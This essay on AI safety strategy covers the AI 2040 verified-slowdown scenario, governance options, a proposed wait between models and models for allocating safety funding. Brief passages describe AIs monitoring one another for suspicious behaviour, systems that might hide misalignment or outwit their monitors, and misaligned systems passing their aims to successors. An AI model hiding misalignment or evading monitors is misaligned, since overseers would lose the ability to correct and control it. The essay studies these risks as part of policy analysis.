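AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown", works through the most cooperative option year by year. The team previously wrote AI 2027, and *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt among the six authors. They present the scenario as a recommendation. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also sketch Plans B, C and D, but these are defined differently from Greenblatt's, so his risk estimates don't apply to them.

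Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that its scenario assumes American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it benefits them. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces the US government that it has lost control of the race. The US proposes joint regulation, and China accepts because it is behind and would rather have an enforced tie. The first constraint in this scenario is therefore political will.

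The next constraint is verification, since neither side trusts the other. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can audit. By the scenario's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips because of customer records and the size of data centres. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that it would add only perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

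In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities at the same pace. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. These systems may not be fully aligned, so for a while safety depends on security. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people.

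Alignment then becomes the constraint. People use the contained systems for alignment research, starting with how to make those systems trustworthy enough to do more of it. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the story, researchers succeed by about 2040, and governments give aligned AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs build superintelligence only after this.

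The paper doesn't recommend going as slowly as possible, because the deal would probably decay. Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, that the treaty expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret.

The paper gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading by 2040. If the deal began in 2029 and the risk were the same each year, that would be about 6% a year. The deal would then have a 73% chance of lasting through five years of alignment research, but only a 28% chance of lasting through twenty. Faster alignment research and a more durable deal are therefore partly interchangeable, and a funder could support either.

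The paper treats a covert project as a lesser concern. It puts the chance that one reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%, partly because the project would have roughly a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Given a 50% chance of the deal breaking down, a breakdown would lead to catastrophe only 30% of the time, even if every catastrophe followed one. Yet Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. These estimates are consistent if the years before a breakdown leave people much better prepared, or if the 15% assumes that the deal mostly holds.

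He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Lawfare notes that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

### Building the ability to stop

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work and later use them together. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", governments leave companies largely to themselves, as they do today. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries deter each other by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

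The two researchers, from MIRI's governance team, are trying to prevent loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. A national project would reduce misuse but concentrate power. It would also make rivals more tempted to go to war, and its alignment team would be working under time pressure.

According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, "Off Switch and Halt" needs the fewest conditions to hold and can succeed in several ways. It also lets governments build the ability to stop before they decide to do so. Officials who don't yet believe in the danger might pay for chip tracking just to enforce export controls. If a frightening incident later changes their minds, they can act within weeks instead of waiting a year or two for equipment. Plan A needs much of the same equipment, so this preparation would be useful under either plan.

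### A wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants a law to slow the stage at which AI starts building better AI. He argues that authoritarian states must not reach that stage first and that companies can build AI safely. He proposes required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a governed pace for all frontier AI development.

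Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly short. If six generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits add only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

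By the same arithmetic, the longer wait would add 12 to 18 months in total, which is within the range of Greenblatt's Plan B. But older models could keep doing research during the wait. If a new model would have doubled the pace, 60 days without it would set progress back only 30 days, and the total delay would fall to between six and nine months. Testers would still get the full 60 or 90 days with each model before it helped to build another. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months in total would be enough, because a system could hide its misalignment and developers might have to restart some training runs.

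Waiting 90 days instead of 14 is largely a coordination problem. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delayed a single model by 90 days while its rivals did not could lose its whole lead.

Anthropic did accept one longer delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 further staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, are moving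 to safety work. This is the company's own account, and the number of fixes doesn't show how serious the faults were. Still, it is an example of extra time both improving security and freeing people for alignment.

### Which condition binds at each stage

The earlier table compared kinds of transition by takeoff speed and polarity. The next table follows a single transition in which several developers start out close together and someone eventually builds superintelligence.

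| Stage | Likely binding constraint | Why | What people must prepare earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Political will | Companies leave known safety measures unused, and governments rarely require them | Laws that let officials act quickly, and evidence that persuades them to |
| AI does most AI research | Coordination | Rivals are months apart, so none can afford a long pause alone | Ways to verify a slowdown, tests for dangerous abilities, and an agency that can extend a wait |
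| Handoff | Technical alignment | People can no longer check most of the work, and a misaligned system could pass its aims to its successors | Years of alignment research, secure data centres, and a rule for who decides that a system is trustworthy |
| After superintelligence | Governance | Whoever directs an obedient superintelligence may answer to nobody | Limits on its owners, and agreements to share its power and benefits |

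The first row is the easiest to dispute. If staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are right that they can't safely release their strongest models, alignment already limits what careful companies can do.

The second stage may be close. The Straits Times cites findings by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is more than the 1.35-times speedup calculated earlier from Claude's share of research in August.

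By the time a stage arrives, it is often too late to start work on its binding constraint. A better guide to what to start on is slack, the time left before people need something minus the time it takes to produce. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If verification equipment is needed by then and takes one to two years to produce, it would have between zero and twelve months of slack at the end of 2026. If work began at the end of 2027, the equipment could arrive up to a year late.

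Alignment has far less slack. If a handoff comes in three years and aligning the systems involved would take ten, the slack is minus seven years. Even if researchers started immediately, they would have to work much faster, or governments would have to postpone the handoff. On these assumptions, alignment deserves an early start even though it becomes the main constraint only at the third stage.

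Cheaper preparations also need an early start. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. It also wants the White House to define each agency's responsibilities. Amodei's waiting period needs this kind of capacity because someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and when a wait should be longer.

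### Where the plans could break

The Plan A scenario depends on some convenient inventions, including reliable lie detectors that help align AIs and keep politicians and executives honest. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally sympathetic review, highlights this forecast and gives only about a 70% chance that the plan would produce many roughly equal AIs. If lie detection failed, both alignment and governance would suffer, so they aren't independent safeguards in this plan.

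A critic of the scenario doubted that millions of AIs as able as the best human experts could work for years without people losing control of them. One of its authors replied that governments would monitor all legal AI research, and that illegal projects would have too little computing power. This reply addresses the worry about secret human projects better than the worry that the AIs would outwit their monitors.

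Tom Davidson calls the computers built during the deal "dry tinder". According to *Additional research for Plan A*, he fears that if the deal fails, both sides could quickly use them to resume the race. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The scenario's answer is to destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapses, but a government might refuse to do this just when it most distrusts its rival. Putting each side's newest machines where the other can reach them is more convincing, because it doesn't rely on goodwill.

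An alternative that Kokotajlo's team considers competitive with its own plan is to restrict the supply of computing power and worry less about algorithms. A supporter commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader fears that somebody could publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough, in which case inspecting giant data centres would protect nobody. The team's plan does include limits on algorithmic progress, but the team also wants companies to publish their research, which makes that progress hard to slow.

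A reader of AI Futures Project's analysis of covert projects argued that China would gain from slowing America even if its own secret project failed. If so, China would be more willing to sign an agreement but harder to trust to keep it.

The scenarios are least convincing on politics. Greenblatt's plans assume a given level of political will, and Plan A assumes American leaders have as much as they need. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that frightened politicians might instead take over the AI companies, a simpler promise to voters than a treaty. The result would resemble Barnett and Scher's national project, which has different dangers.

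Political will also changes with events. One Plan A author expects it to grow as AI affects more of people's lives, but warns that a deal struck late, when AI is already speeding up its own development, would be much more vulnerable to secret projects. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a deal this year, and that deal would have an 80% chance of working. In two years they would have a 30% chance of agreeing, but the deal would have only a 50% chance of working. The overall chance of getting a deal that works would be 8% this year and 15% in two years. If building the inspection equipment in the meantime raised the later deal's chance of working to 70%, the overall chance would rise to 21%.

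## What broad and targeted work are worth under each model

A funder who knows which work needs an early start still has to choose among several kinds. A million dollars could pay for alignment research, work to get existing safety techniques adopted, better security, or broad work such as explaining AI risk to officials.

### Four uses for a million dollars

The table uses the earlier chain, in which alignment has a 0.3 chance of success, adoption 0.6, coordination 0.5 and security 0.8. The second column shows what a million dollars might buy, and the columns after it show how much that would add to the overall chance of a safe transition. The last column also includes a separate route, a halt to superintelligence with a 0.2 chance of working. All the gains are invented, and are given in hundredths of a percentage point because a million dollars is small compared with the problem.

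| Use of $1 million | What it buys | Strict bottleneck | Chain | Chain or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1 on alignment | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Adoption work | 2.5 on adoption | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Security | 2 on security | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Broad work | 0.4 on everything, including the halt | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

If alignment is a strict bottleneck, broad work should take priority over alignment research only if it helps alignment more, which it might do by bringing about a long delay in AI development.

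Under the chain model, the top three options are so close that small changes in the assumed gains reorder them. Alignment research ranks above adoption work if the million buys a gain of more than 1.25 instead of 1. Broad work ranks first if it adds slightly over 0.5 to each condition instead of 0.4. Nobody can predict a grant's effect that precisely, so someone who believes in the chain model has little reason to insist on one of the three over the others.

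Broad work scores highest in the last column because it also makes a halt more likely. It would still match adoption work if it added only 0.05 to the chance of a halt. But a campaign aimed solely at a halt would beat broad work, gaining more than 0.6. These numbers therefore support work on the neglected route more than broad work.

A million dollars can go to any of these uses, but a person's skills limit which ones they can work on. Fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people for AI safety research in 2026, while organisations struggled to find experienced researchers to supervise them. One more newcomer may therefore add little to alignment research, whereas an experienced supervisor could make several newcomers productive. Extra money can also go unspent, because only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants.

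### What existing effort suggests

Nobody has measured what a million dollars buys in each area, so people often use the amount of effort each problem already gets as a shortcut. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, suggests that the value of the next dollar may halve each time funding doubles. He gives the example of animal welfare. Even if AI aligned with humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals, work on the remaining 20% chance of a bad outcome gets far less than a fifth of AI safety's funding, so the next dollar may do more good there.

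In an online comment, MacAskill guessed, without giving a calculation, that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much effort as AI-enabled concentration of power. If he is right, the same inverse rule favours extra work on concentration of power, unless that problem is at least ten times less important or ten times harder to reduce.

Headcounts are roughly consistent with his view. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that a few dozen people work on the problem and that, as of September 2025, there had been a single public grant round of $4 million, though more money was available privately. A count that year found about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and related work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. If "a few dozen" means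 40 and "a few thousand" means 3,000, then for each person working on power concentration there are 15 in technical AI safety, or 75 working on the most important AI challenges overall.

Both totals are rough. The lower one is based mostly on organisations' websites. It includes only 40 safety researchers from Anthropic and misses people at institutions that don't describe their work as AI safety. The higher one covers every major AI risk, so it isn't a count of alignment researchers.

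However, a problem's neglect makes the next person more valuable only if that person has something useful to do. 80,000 Hours advises most people not to work directly on concentration of power yet. It has no projects it would confidently send many people to, and it warns that clumsy work could give power-seekers ideas or start a scramble for control.

The rule also gives implausible results for narrow fields. An AI classifier sorted 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It put 657 in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, and nine in control, which tries to keep untrusted models from doing harm. The rule implies that the next control paper is 73 times as valuable as the next interpretability paper. That is probably wrong, partly because much control research appears outside conferences.

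### Researchers, advocates and money

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports its case for advocacy with a ratio of about 3.6 governance researchers per advocate in the United States. The figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. He used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

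Green-Lowe made snap judgements about who worked on what, and he had an interest in the result because his group was losing its funding. He also left out the group's ten staff. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

Knowing the exact ratio of researchers to advocates wouldn't show what the ratio should be. Suppose influence on policy depends on research multiplied by advocacy, and a 1% increase in either helps equally. Then adding one advocate does 3.6 times as much good as adding one researcher. The two would do equal good only if a 1% increase in research helped 3.6 times as much as a 1% increase in advocacy. Green-Lowe thinks that is implausible, because researchers support advocates much as surveyors support carpenters. A thousand carpenters could keep a surveyor busy, but two carpenters would gain more from a third carpenter than from a surveyor.

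His comparison assumes that advocates reliably produce results, as carpenters do. Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying which found that most factors did not predict whether a campaign would succeed. One of the best predictors was how many former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. A million dollars might therefore achieve more if spent on two or three well-connected former officials than on ten newcomers.

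Funding figures are more recent but no more reliable. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Under the inverse rule, that growth would cut the value of the next dollar by about 70% in a year. But the totals count some grants twice, and several entries are guesses. For instance, the 2026 figure for the donor adviser Longview is a guess made by doubling its growth in the first half of the year.

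The largest entry for 2025 is $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), counting only public grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the foundation's total for all causes at over $1 billion.

These totals don't show how much goes to each condition. Dickens's report gives a quick estimate that work to turn safety ideas into laws and company practice gets less than 10% as much as research, though he says he hasn't seriously tried to measure the split. If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports adoption work under the chain model but makes no difference under a strict alignment bottleneck.

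Money for AI safety may soon become much less scarce. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes an estimate of roughly $40 billion a year in new giving to all causes from Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would more than double the field's total funding for 2026. Capable people would then be harder to find than grants, which would strengthen the case for doing the work directly rather than earning money to donate.

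### Buying time for every problem

Dickens proposes a worldwide pause on building superintelligence as the best broad intervention. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that any one of the problems left after alignment could ruin the future. A pause would give people more time to work on all of them, while most research addresses one at a time.

Dickens also doubts that separate research projects can finish in time. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25–75%. He argues that if such AI can help solve a problem, working on the problem now has little benefit, and if it can't, there is little hope of finding a solution before the AI arrives. He allows one exception, for problems that people can solve in time only if they start immediately, but thinks it unlikely to apply.

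This dilemma is too strict, because partial progress is also valuable. People can audit models for secret loyalties and protect whistleblowers, as 80,000 Hours recommends, without a complete theory of political power. MacAskill and Moorhouse's agreements between rivals also fit the exception, because countries can make them only before anyone knows who will win.

The case for a pause is stronger when there are many problems. Suppose five remain, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, and all must be solved. The chance of success is about 3%. Completely solving one would raise it to 6%, while a pause that raised each problem's chance to 70% would raise it to 17%. Making such a pause 23 percentage points more likely would therefore be worth as much as solving one problem. If there were only one problem, solving it would be worth two and a half times as much as a guaranteed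 pause. Dickens himself says direct work might be better in that case.

The comparison also depends on how likely unsolved problems are to turn out well anyway. Dickens, for example, puts that chance at 80% for animals. If each of the five problems has a 90% chance of turning out well and a pause raises it to 94%, the probability of a pause has to rise by 46 percentage points to match the value of completely solving one problem. Someone who expects most problems to resolve themselves should value a pause less, even though it removes the same share of each risk.

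The most obvious objection to a coordinated pause is that it may not be feasible. Dickens concedes that a pause would be hard to achieve and that campaigning for one might not be the most cost-effective choice, but he thinks it would be easier than solving every problem quickly without one. He notes that AI regulation is popular with the American public and that California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because of a veto, though the bill would have required much less than a worldwide halt. A volunteer who commented on his essay reports winning some support from all three Arizona politicians they had lobbied, one of whom quietly backs a ban on superintelligence. This is encouraging, but politicians can give quiet support much more easily than they can cast a vote that AI companies oppose.

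AI 2040 puts the chance of something like its negotiated slowdown at only 5–20%. A campaign's value depends on how much it changes that chance, so the low figure alone doesn't determine what a campaign is worth. But adding 23 points would more than double even the highest estimate, and no single campaign is likely to do that.

It is also unclear what people would do with the time. Companies already work on alignment but mostly ignore the other problems. Forty people working on concentration of power throughout a ten-year pause would put in 400 person-years, as much as 600 alignment researchers put in every eight months. Dickens also acknowledges that a pause might not help with problems most people don't care about, such as the welfare of AI systems. A pause would therefore do far more good if somebody also paid for targeted work during it.

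The best time to pause may not be now. One commenter on Dickens's essay would prefer to pause once AI can greatly speed up work on the remaining problems, without letting the pause concentrate power. Another fears that stopping early would leave humanity without technology it needs to survive other dangers. Dickens answers in a report that people who study existential risk mostly think AI is 10 to 100 times as dangerous as all other sources combined. That is a good reply if a pause substantially reduces the danger from AI, but not if developers resume the race afterwards.

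### When broad work is too thin

Broad programmes can also fail by giving each condition too little money. If ten projects each need $3 million to achieve anything, dividing $10 million equally among them achieves nothing, while the same money could fully fund three. A fund that tries to improve institutions, public understanding, security and coordination all at once runs this risk.

Spreading money too thinly is less of a danger with a pause campaign, because it makes one demand, though success would help with many problems. Two of Dickens's four top project ideas are similarly specific: talking to policymakers about existential risk and writing bills for them to sponsor. Some technical work also has wide effects. Alignment audits, for example, make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's aims, so they guard against both human power grabs and AI takeover. Funders worried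 about spreading their money too thinly can look for narrow projects like these.

### Choosing without knowing the model

Someone unsure which model is right can average the results. If the three models in the first table are equally likely, alignment research scores 0.48, broad work 0.40, adoption work 0.18 and security 0.11. Alignment research scores highest as long as the strict bottleneck has more than about a 23% chance of being right and the other two models are equally likely.

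Alignment work scores well partly because the strict bottleneck model is optimistic. The overall chance of success is 0.3 under that model, compared with 0.07 under the chain model. People who doubt that everything else goes well whenever alignment does should give the bottleneck model less weight, and as that weight falls, broad work soon becomes worth more than alignment work.

A small donor who has worked out these averages does not need to split a gift. Suppose alignment gets $300 million a year and adoption gets $50 million, the inverse rule holds, and a funder starting from zero would give alignment three times as much as adoption. The next dollar then does twice as much good on adoption. A $1 million gift barely changes this ratio, so a donor who gave half to each would lose a quarter of the benefit of giving it all to adoption.

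A funder with $200 million would do best to give $87.5 million to adoption and $112.5 million to alignment, at which point the next dollar is equally valuable in both. It would split the money even if it were certain about every number, because returns diminish as it spends.

Many small donors can have the same effect as one large funder if they all follow the same advice. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If a thousand of them then gave $1 million each to the same neglected field, the last gifts would do far less good than the first. Donors would therefore need to check what others have given before relying on last year's figures.

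People have better reasons to split their working time than small donors have to split their money. A researcher's first few hours a month explaining results to officials may achieve more than the last few hours in the laboratory, and those hours with officials make it easier to change careers if the evidence changes. But part-time advocates get less practice and know fewer people in government than full-time ones. For many researchers, spending several years on one kind of work and then reconsidering may be better than doing two jobs at once.

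### Paying to find out

If the three models are equally likely, a funder who learned which was true and then funded the best option would do about 30% more good than one who always funded alignment research. The first funder could spend nearly a quarter of its budget on learning which model was true and still do as much good as the other. No study could provide that much certainty, but the potential gain is large enough that testing the models probably deserves more than a token grant.

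Only information that could change the choice is worth gathering. If we learned that security was 0.7 instead of 0.8, the top-ranked use in each column of the first table would stay the same. But adoption would move ahead of broad work in the last column if we learned that broad work can't make a halt more likely.

Some of these questions can be tested. A group that briefs legislators could approach a random half of its list first, then compare how many from each half sponsor a bill. A funder could pay for a free library of safety techniques and see which companies use it. If careless developers ignored the library even when it took almost no money or effort to use, reducing the safety tax further would not help much, and the case for making safeguards compulsory would be stronger.

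Large funders should pay for such tests and publish the results. Improving the use of $1.8 billion by 1% is worth $18 million, while the same improvement is worth only $1,000 to someone giving $100,000.
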